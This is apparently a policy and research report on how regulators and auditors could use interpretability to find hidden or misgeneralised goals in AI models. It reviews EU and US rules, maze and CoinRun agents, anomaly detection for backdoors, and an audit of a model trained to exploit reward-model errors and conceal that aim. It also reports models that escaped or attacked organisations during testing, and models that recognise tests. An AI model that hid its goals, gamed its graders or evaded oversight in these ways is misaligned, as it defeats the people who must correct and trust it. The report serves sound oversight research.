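The Code does not mention interpretability, but it requires that the people who evaluate a model have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", to its activations, its written reasoning and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if the model's internal numbers changed slightly. How strong this requirement is depends on what "appropriate" means. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

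The Code's glossary is of limited help, since appropriate measures can be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, match each of these standards to a level of access:

- At AL1, evaluators have black-box access, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, and minimal information. Charnock and colleagues treat this as best practice and think it might suit a minor update.
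- At AL2, evaluators have "grey-box" access and substantial information. They see some of the internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. This level corresponds to the state of the art and might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- At AL3, evaluators have full white-box access, including activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further, plus comprehensive information. This is the "more innovative" level. It might suit a step change in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

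On this reading, a developer could offer state-of-the-art access and still keep much of the model closed. That might be enough for some interpretability work, because a linear probe needs only activations from a useful layer. Evaluators would need AL3 to retrain the model, for instance to plant a goal in it and see whether the developer's audit finds it.

Charnock and colleagues devised these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they expect the standards to change. The case for deep access is stronger when evaluators are looking for hidden goals. Developers have reasons to resist, because an evaluator could leak trade secrets and even next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can mostly address these risks. For example, a developer can let evaluators run some white-box tools through a controlled interface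 without handing over the weights.

Evaluators also need time. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A week would be very short for fitting probes to an unfamiliar model and checking that they work.

### Enforcement since August 2026

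The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security reports that the office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU-Kommission* (2026), a summary of the Commission's position in the German trade publication etailment. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself.

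The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set as covering safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

That power matters for interpretability because a regulator with its own testing team would not have to rely on the developer's claims about what white-box methods can show. But the AI Office would need staff who can do the testing. In their 2025 statement, the chairs of the drafting group urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and said it had to change how it recruits technical experts.

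The first serious test of the rules concerns models that did harm before release or outside normal use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. At that point, the Commission had officially only sent requests for information.

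*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, and Bloomberg notes that the Act contains exemptions for research. The Code covers more than the moment of release, because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development. A rule that made developers look for unintended goals just before release would have come too late for a model that broke out during a test.

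### California, New York and Illinois

American states have taken a different approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals and finds four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks, and take measures to reduce those risks. Most of the American bills include loss of control among the risks. The bills apply to catastrophes, defined by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

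California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois had approved a third law, SB 315, by mid-2026.

SB 53 is what this report calls a reporting requirement. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this as a way to produce evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. Large developers must describe how they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, according to the extract from the law in METR's *Example Safety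 and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). If white-box audits became a consensus practice, developers would have to address them, but there is no consensus as long as the biggest companies disagree about their value.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its example to show how a developer might meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. A model reaches its sample threshold for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer can test a model directly against that threshold. No equivalent score exists for having the wrong goal, so a numerical standard would have to apply to the audit, as a detection rate does. The state laws contain no such standard.

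This leaves the quality of the frameworks largely to the companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks. Under the proposal, a federal regulator would set minimum standards, and developers would have to explain why their evaluation methods are sufficient, including for misalignment and loss of control. If one developer demonstrated a stronger method, the regulator could raise the standard for everyone. This would be a reasonable way to bring in interpretability, since a developer relying on behavioural tests alone would have to defend that choice. ARI does not propose a detection rate.

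The states also disagree about outside evaluators. In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire one, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. The same requirement was dropped from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Outside evaluation is now optional under both laws, as CSIS explains, but Illinois made it mandatory. That is potentially the most useful state provision for interpretability, but much depends on how much access evaluators get. Even an independent evaluator cannot run a probe if they can only query the model through an ordinary interface.

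### Federal review, the Accord and the bills in Congress

America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, recommends investing in interpretability breakthroughs, but the administration has generally opposed new duties on developers. Its opposition softened somewhat in 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

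In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, directing a group led by the National Security Agency to devise a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that participation is voluntary because an executive order cannot create a licensing regime without a law behind it. The White House decided to keep the framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers see the models' activations or look for unintended goals.

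Voluntary review can still have force when the government can apply pressure in other ways. That summer, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for its first two weeks. ARI says that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the United States already has something like a release condition, but developers cannot prepare for it. A developer might spend months on a white-box audit without knowing whether the reviewers would give it any weight. De Mooy accepts that the government has to classify some technical details, but wants it to publish the standard of evidence and give written reasons for each decision.

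In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and relies on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Auditors could use interpretability in these audits, but a company would not break the law by leaving interpretability out.

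Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, but several proposals were in circulation:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one section would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
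- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, includes independent audits and security testing, as De Mooy describes it.

Anthropic has called for a federal law that makes developers test for loss of control. Such tests would have real consequences if unsafe models could be blocked. Whether interpretability played any part would depend on what the tests had to show. A federal law could also leave fewer ways to require interpretability than there are now. The FRONTIER Act's section on state laws might remove Illinois's mandatory outside evaluations and stop another state from requiring white-box audits. In November, Trahan proposed an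 alternative that would let more protective state laws stand.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks. But Trump remains president, and the firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### A developer that tests only behaviour

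Suppose a company has trained a language model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, above both the EU and the American thresholds. For a month, its testers try to provoke the model into misbehaving. They also put it in simulated offices where it could switch off its own monitoring. An outside evaluator questions it through an ordinary interface and reads its written reasoning. The model behaves well throughout. The company states in its report that nobody looked at the model's activations.

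| Rule | Form of the requirement | Are behavioural tests enough? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Reporting | Yes, if the company's own published framework promises nothing more |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Reporting, plus an outside evaluation | Probably, unless the evaluator is entitled to see more |
| Executive Order 14409 | Access for the government, voluntary | No law requires more, but the reviewers' criteria are secret |
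| White House Accord | Audits, voluntary | No law requires more |
| Article 55 of the AI Act | A named method, adversarial testing, plus state-of-the-art evaluation | Open |
| EU Code of Practice | Reporting, plus access to internals "as appropriate" | Open |

None of these rules sets a detection rate, so the company doesn't have to show that its tests would have caught a model with a bad goal.

In the EU, the answer depends on whether white-box work is part of the state of the art in looking for unintended goals. The company could point out that the Code's examples of evaluation methods do not include interpretability, and that Charnock and colleagues place full white-box access beyond the state of the art. The AI Office could reply that the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, and that Anthropic already uses interpretability in its alignment assessments. At present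 the company would probably win this argument, because a regulator would find it hard to insist on a method whose reliability is still disputed. Its position would weaken each time a competitor adopted white-box audits and found something that behavioural tests had missed.

The company's position would also be harder if some of the model's reasoning had included "this looks like a test". The company would then know that its results might not carry over to ordinary use, and the Code would require it to minimise the risk of deception with state-of-the-art techniques. More realistic simulations might satisfy the AI Office. But if the model stopped mentioning tests, the company could not tell from its outputs whether the model no longer recognised them or had learned not to mention them. White-box evidence would be most useful in this situation, and the AI Office would have its best argument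 for demanding it.

The Code also gives the company a reason not to look for hidden motives, because signatories must report all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding a systemic risk. If the company ran a verbaliser and got an ambiguous hint of a hidden motive, it would have to report the hint and explain why it released the model anyway. It could avoid this by not running the verbaliser. A duty to report therefore works better alongside a duty to carry out some white-box work, or at least to justify leaving it out.

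## Agents that learned the wrong goal in coin and maze games

Researchers usually test audits on models in which they have planted a goal. Some small game-playing agents, however, learned a wrong goal in ordinary training, and researchers have studied one of them in some detail. They found parts of its network that track the intended goal and parts that favour the wrong one, and they could partly control where the agent went. But they already knew how it failed, and most of their methods relied on situations in which the two goals conflict. An auditor who had only the training situations would probably have missed the problem, and might even have been reassured.

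### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and can score only by getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

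The agent made this mistake much less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and less often still when more of them did. Because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by chance, the researchers also worked out how often the agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin did attract it somewhat.

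In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger area around the corner. This helped too, but the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large. So how much the training situations vary may matter, as well as whether they vary at all.

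An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In a third game, agents scored by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped the agents score. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them.

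Learned goals are also easy to misdescribe. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it appeared to follow colour more than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a different explanation, based on over 1,000 agents trained in a simpler version of the maze. The agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to detect the yellow line by either its red values or its green ones. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels.

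Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found rare exceptions. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If larger models vary in this way, a developer that audits a model and then retrains it with the same data and code can't assume the new model has the same goal, and would have to audit it too.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

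The statistical definition that Langosco and colleagues use to separate a wrong goal from a loss of competence rests on two probabilities of the agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward R, and p_dev is its probability if the agent is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule without pursuing anything. Each is an average over the possible rewards or devices, with weights η for how plausible each one is before the path is observed. When an agent earns little of the intended reward, a larger p_agt suggests that it learned the wrong goal, and a larger p_dev suggests that it lost its capabilities.

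The researchers calculated these values in a small grid where the only possible goals were to reach particular squares. One path led straight to the square where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had taken it. The probability was only 0.07 for a path from a policy that had memorised its route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. A path to the correct square also scored 0.9999, so the first agent's low reward, not this probability, shows that its goal was wrong.

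The same calculation can suggest which wrong goal the agent has, because some rewards explain its path better than others. But Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how plausible each goal is. The calculation also needs the agent's path in the new setting, so a developer could use it before release only by testing the agent in that setting.

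Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic, the component used in training to estimate how much reward is to come. Another component, the actor, chooses the moves. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An auditor who examined only the critic would therefore have found a different wrong goal from the one the agent acted on.

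### Inside the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. The researchers ran it on about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was elsewhere and the route to the cheese split from the route to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes. The researchers could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Generally, the further away the cheese was, the less likely the agent was to go for it. They concluded that the agent had at least two goals, and that the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

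The researchers then looked for activations that tracked the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each 16 squares by 16, which roughly map onto the maze. The researchers compared the activations for the same maze with the cheese in different places. In 11 of the channels, the activations were high wherever the cheese was.

To check whether the agent used these channels, they ran it on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. This is causal evidence that the channels influence the agent mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

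Next, the researchers tried to steer the agent by hand. They chose a spot in the maze and set a single activation there, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value. The agent often walked towards that spot and ignored the real cheese. They measured their control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a target. Averaged over all the squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this measure was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

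The edits gave less control over the agent than a reader might infer from these figures. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 has about a 1.3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a mistake, although it may recover from a mistake and get there later. The edits worked worst on squares far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

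The researchers also tried steering vectors. They made the first by subtracting the agent's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the vector had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top right corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner more strongly, but subtracting it did not make the agent go there less. A developer who wanted to repair the agent would need to strengthen its pursuit of the cheese or weaken its pursuit of the corner, and the vectors did neither.

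Another researcher studied the last convolutional layer of the same network, close to where it chooses a move, and found that channel 121 helps to explain the failure. When the cheese was in the top right area and the channel's total activation was high, the route to the cheese almost certainly led up. High activation was a much less reliable sign of this when the cheese was elsewhere, but the agent still acted on it. In a sample of mazes where the total was high, the agent went up 95% of the time and usually did not find the cheese. Channel 73 did much the same for moves to the right.

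The researcher then altered channel 121 and ran the agent on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the change, so the channel is one cause of the failure but not the only one. Channels 121 and 73 each favour a direction, and an agent that keeps going up and right ends up in the top right corner. Neither channel seems to represent that corner as a place to reach. At least part of the wrong "goal" may be a set of habits, which an auditor searching for a represented goal could easily overlook.

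### Whether an auditor could have known before the cheese moved

An auditor who examined the maze agent using only its training mazes might well have found the 11 channels that track the cheese, because the cheese moved a little within its 5 × 5 area. The auditor could have edited those channels, watched the agent follow the edits, and reported that it was looking for cheese. That report would have been true, but it would have left out the agent's attraction to the corner.

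Channel 121 would have misled the auditor just as much. In training, a high total almost always meant that the cheese was up, so the auditor could reasonably have labelled the channel "the cheese is up". Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere show that the label is wrong. A probe for red boxes in the warehouse has the same weakness.

The CoinRun critic provides a better clue. Langosco and colleagues calculated which parts of the image most affected its estimates, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. An auditor could have done the same calculation on ordinary training levels. The result would have been ambiguous, because the wall was a reliable sign of a coin and so might have affected the estimates even if the agent was pursuing only coins. But the auditor would have had good reason to move the coin away from the wall and see what the agent did.

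White-box tools could therefore be useful for suggesting tests, even if they can't settle which goal an agent learned. Mini and colleagues knew both candidate goals from the start, and anyone who knows them can test the agent by moving the cheese, which is quicker and more conclusive than studying channels. A deceptive model in a situation that developers cannot stage is a harder case, and the maze agent provides little evidence about it because the agent does not hide anything.

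### Two classifiers that give the same answers

The auditor faces a case of a more general problem, in which two systems behave identically on all the available data but for different reasons. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, has proposed studying it with classifiers, which are simpler than agents. In his setup, two classifiers give the same output for every input in an ambiguous dataset, but only one classifies the inputs in the intended way. The auditor has to work out which will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs. They may examine the activations, but they have no labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree. In the hardest version, they don't even have unlabelled ones.

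Marks and his colleagues solved a simple case. They used a small language model to classify people's professions from texts in which profession and gender always went together. The classifier mostly learned to identify gender instead of profession. On balanced texts, where gender did not predict profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62% of the time.

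They showed that an auditor could discover this without the balanced texts. They trained sparse autoencoders on the model and measured which features had the most causal influence on the classifier's answers to the ambiguous texts. Of the 67 most influential features, 55 appeared to concern gender. Switching these off raised the classifier's accuracy on profession to 89%, and then retraining its final layer on the same ambiguous texts raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced texts.

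The maze experiments lack this kind of evidence, which came from inside the model and did not require an example that separated the two goals. If the warehouse firm found that its robot's decisions depended on features for redness rather than features for fragility, it would know that something was wrong before a supplier changed the packaging.

But somebody has to recognise that a feature is irrelevant to the task. This was easy when the feature was gender and the task was to classify professions. In the maze, a feature for "go up" would seem relevant, because any agent that solves mazes sometimes has to go up. Marks raises a harder example, a classifier that has learned to report what intelligent people believe instead of what is true. He expects the method to fail there, because an auditor could not distinguish the two kinds of feature. He is more hopeful about cases in which a bad model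 must attend to something suspicious, such as the cameras that its overseers rely on.

It is also unclear how little information the method needs. The researchers interpreted the features using a general collection of texts, and a commenter suggested that the method depended on examples in that collection that separate gender from profession. Marks thought the ambiguous texts alone would have worked about as well, but accepted that subtler behaviours in larger models might cause more trouble.

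### Flagging unusual internal processes

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not require interpreting a model's features. It aims to flag an output when the model produced it through an unusual internal process, even if nobody can describe that process. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of an AI system that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. The system may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC wants to tell these cases apart even though the predicted pictures look the same.

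Researchers collect a trusted set of inputs on which they believe the model works normally. They record the model's activations or other internal measurements on that set, then flag new inputs on which the measurements look different. The method can therefore run while a model is in use, and could flag a situation that nobody foresaw before release.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea for EleutherAI, an AI research group, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions properly when the prompt contained a name from one list and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first list. The detectors then had to identify when a model was using the faulty rule on harder questions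 with new names.

The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral but 0.76 on Llama. When the researchers also gave the detectors the unlabelled test questions, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Detectors did very well on arithmetic with both models. On questions about city populations, they averaged 0.91 on Mistral but 0.49 on Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned the faulty rule there too. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

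EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its more sophisticated detectors, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer, consistently beat detectors that use activations alone. EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and said it would give the work lower priority.

Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. This matters for audits because Bowman's plan to combine several imperfect checks depends on the checks failing independently, and these detectors would not. Detectors on Mistral also averaged only 0.52 on a set of science questions, possibly because the correct answer shifted from nearly always "true" on the easy questions to nearly always "false" on the hard ones. Audits for goal misgeneralisation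 could face a similar problem, because it appears when situations change, and many of a model's activations may then look unusual for harmless reasons.

The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that anomaly detection first needs better ways to divide a network into its mechanisms. Current dictionary methods, such as sparse autoencoders, show which features are active but not which mechanism the network is using.

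Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, have since reported much stronger results by changing the model's weights instead of examining its activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how well the model performs on the trusted examples and how strongly it still favours its original answer to the new input. If the two measures rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same mechanisms for the new input as for the trusted examples. If they do not, the method flags the input.

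Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and a particular trigger sets off. On language models, they report an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor they tried, even when the attacker had disguised the activations. Researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively of their own accord, so Keenan and colleagues use backdoors instead and hope the method will also work on such models.

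The backdoor detector may not work on misgeneralised goals, and the theory behind it suggests why. According to that theory, a backdoor must depend on the weights in ways that barely affect normal performance, since otherwise ordinary tests would expose it. The detector relies on this difference to separate backdoors from the trusted examples. But a misgeneralised goal helps to produce the normal performance. The maze agent went up and to the right throughout training, which usually brought it to the cheese, so any trusted set drawn from its training mazes would include the faulty habit as normal. When the cheese moves, the detector might flag the maze because it looks new, but it could then also flag an agent with the right goal. If it compares only the processes behind the agent's moves, it may find nothing unusual, because the agent is doing what it did in training.

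## The 2025 blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

The maze agent did not conceal its goal, so it cannot show how well an audit would work on a model that does. In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of such an audit, using a language model they had trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified its goal, all by finding documents describing it that Marks and colleagues had planted in the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for how well interpretability works alone.

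### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgement and scores the chatbot's answers. Reward models make mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers gave a chatbot the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whether or not its answers deserved them.

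The researchers first invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was that they prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even for an omelette. Another was that they mark down health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on many AI-written documents, styled as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, that presented the errors as real. This taught the model about the errors but did not make it exploit them, so in further training they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the 52. The resulting model readily admitted that it wanted high scores. The researchers therefore also trained it never to say so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

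At this point, the model might have learned 47 separate habits, or it might have learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour. Both explanations fit the training, just as "red" and "fragile" did in the warehouse. The researchers told the two apart by using the five errors they had held back. The model exploited those too, although their only connection to the other 47 was the claim in the documents that reward models favour all of them.

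The researchers also tested the model on errors it had never encountered. They showed it news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, and then asked about an unrelated article. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's tendency to favour preferences attributed to reward models over those attributed to others, such as a mathematician, grew by 11 percentage points over training. The effect is modest, but 47 separately learned habits would not explain it.

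Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and found that the result depended on the training method. When they trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, it exploited the held-back errors more. When they only trained it to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited them less than before, possibly because of how they had filtered the examples. The same documents could produce either a general goal or a narrower set of habits. The researchers could check which one the model had learned because they had written the documents and knew which inputs would distinguish the two, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model would have to guess which inputs to test.

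### Four teams and what each could use

The people who trained the model told the auditing teams nothing about how they had trained it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. Marks told VentureBeat that such audits took teams a few days.

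The teams first investigated freely. The organisers then gave them one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to list all 52 behaviours and say that the model exploited errors in reward models.

Some of the teams' methods needed no access to the model's internals. The teams chatted with the model and collected its many odd answers. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening of its answer, as if the model were privately planning what not to mention, and it sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid the subject of reward models. These were useful hints, but none of them explained why the model put chocolate in sushi, and when asked, it said that the chocolate added depth of flavour.

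The breakthrough came when teams found the planted documents, which made up a very small part of the training data. They could then copy the errors from the documents or ask the model what it knew about errors in reward models. One researcher on the fastest team found the documents in 90 minutes.

The only team that failed had no access to the training data, and Anthropic concludes that this access was crucial. That is probably right, but the team also lacked the model's weights, so its failure cannot show which of the two it needed more. In the online discussion of Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, one reader doubted that the team was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting models to break their rules. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

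### From a chocolate omelette to the training documents

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to see which features became active when the model was given sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors". The team then read the training texts on which each of these features was most active. One feature led the team to the planted documents.

This astonished the researchers, because the team seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. The researchers later thought the feature might only have matched the topic, since the team's sentence and the planted documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. To check, they ran the same sentence through semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query and does not involve the audited model. It found the documents just as well. The team's success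 is therefore no evidence that interpretability can find something that semantic search would miss.

Anthropic then describes a harder test, in which the auditor starts from a suspicious answer and has no idea what the cause might be:

1. The auditor asks for an omelette recipe, and the model adds chocolate.
2. The auditor records the activations while the model writes the recipe, and the autoencoder breaks them down into features.
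3. The auditor looks up the training texts on which each active feature responds most strongly. Many of the features concern cooking, but some concern errors in reward models.
4. These features lead the auditor to the planted documents, which describe the other errors.
5. The auditor switches the features off and on to see whether they cause the model to add chocolate. The researchers found that they did.

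Semantic search fails this test. The recipe's text doesn't refer to reward models, so searching the training data for similar texts only turns up more recipes, and the auditor can find the connection only in the activations. The last step also provides causal evidence, which a document search can't provide.

Two things made the test easier than it might be with another model. A feature about reward models is plainly out of place in a recipe, just as the gender features were in the classifier of professions. The researchers had also trained the autoencoder on the planted documents, which made it more likely to have a feature for them.

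Sheshadri and colleagues applied a general-purpose autoencoder to their Llama model. Although the autoencoder had never processed the planted documents, they found a feature that became active when the model exploited many different errors, for instance by adding needless decimal points, recommending films or urging people to vote. The feature was also active on the planted documents. On ordinary text, it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, and only partly to writing about AI, so an auditor could easily have labelled it "technical content" and not investigated further. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the goal.

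### Getting the model to talk

After the game, the researchers studied eight auditing techniques, now knowing the model's hidden objective. Besides semantic search and the autoencoder, they tried methods that use a chatbot's ability to play other characters. They had trained the model to conceal its objective when it spoke as the assistant, but not when it played other characters.

In one version, the researchers let the model write the user's next message, and the imaginary user sometimes asked a revealing question. In another, they had the model continue a third-person description of the assistant, such as a sentence about its strange recipes that broke off just before giving the cause. The user's messages revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of samples, and the third-person descriptions did so in 11.4%. An auditor would therefore have about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing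 answer from 100 attempts at the first method or ten at the second, but would still have to recognise that answer as the important one.

These methods need neither weights nor training data, so the fourth team's failure does not prove that black-box auditing was hopeless. But the methods may be easy to defeat. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their Llama model to resist an automated interrogator, and both methods then revealed almost nothing, although the training had not targeted either one. The feature that tracked the errors remained active in the same model. This is a point in favour of white-box methods, since training a model not to talk about a goal does not necessarily remove the goal's traces from its activations.

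### What the data contributed and what interpretability added

An auditor can learn a lot from the training data alone. Anthropic published a transcript in which an AI agent audits the Haiku model by chatting with it and searching the data, without interpretability tools. Early on, the agent guessed that training with a reward model had given Haiku a commercial bias. At step 126, it searched the data and found an invented Oxford study that described the errors.

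The agent then continued for another 650 steps and made its answer worse. Its final report attributed the model's behaviour to fabricated documents on a much wider range of subjects. It listed 139 behaviours, including giving several examples where one would do, which is common in chatbots. The search had found the right documents but could not establish which odd behaviours came from them. Switching features off might have helped, because it tests whether a particular behaviour depends on the planted errors.

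Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives a better comparison of the tools, because agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time. This rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Both semantic search and the interpretability tools were key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so the success rates may be too high. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so the tools that help agents most may not be the ones that help people most.

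An audit shows what interpretability can do by itself only if the auditor has no access to the training data. Anthropic withheld that data when it later tested its verbaliser on this model. The verbaliser helped the automated auditor find the hidden goal, although most attempts still failed.

This matters for any rule about outside evaluators. An evaluator who can only send prompts has the same access as the fourth team. One who also gets activations is better off, but still lacks the evidence that all three winning teams relied on.

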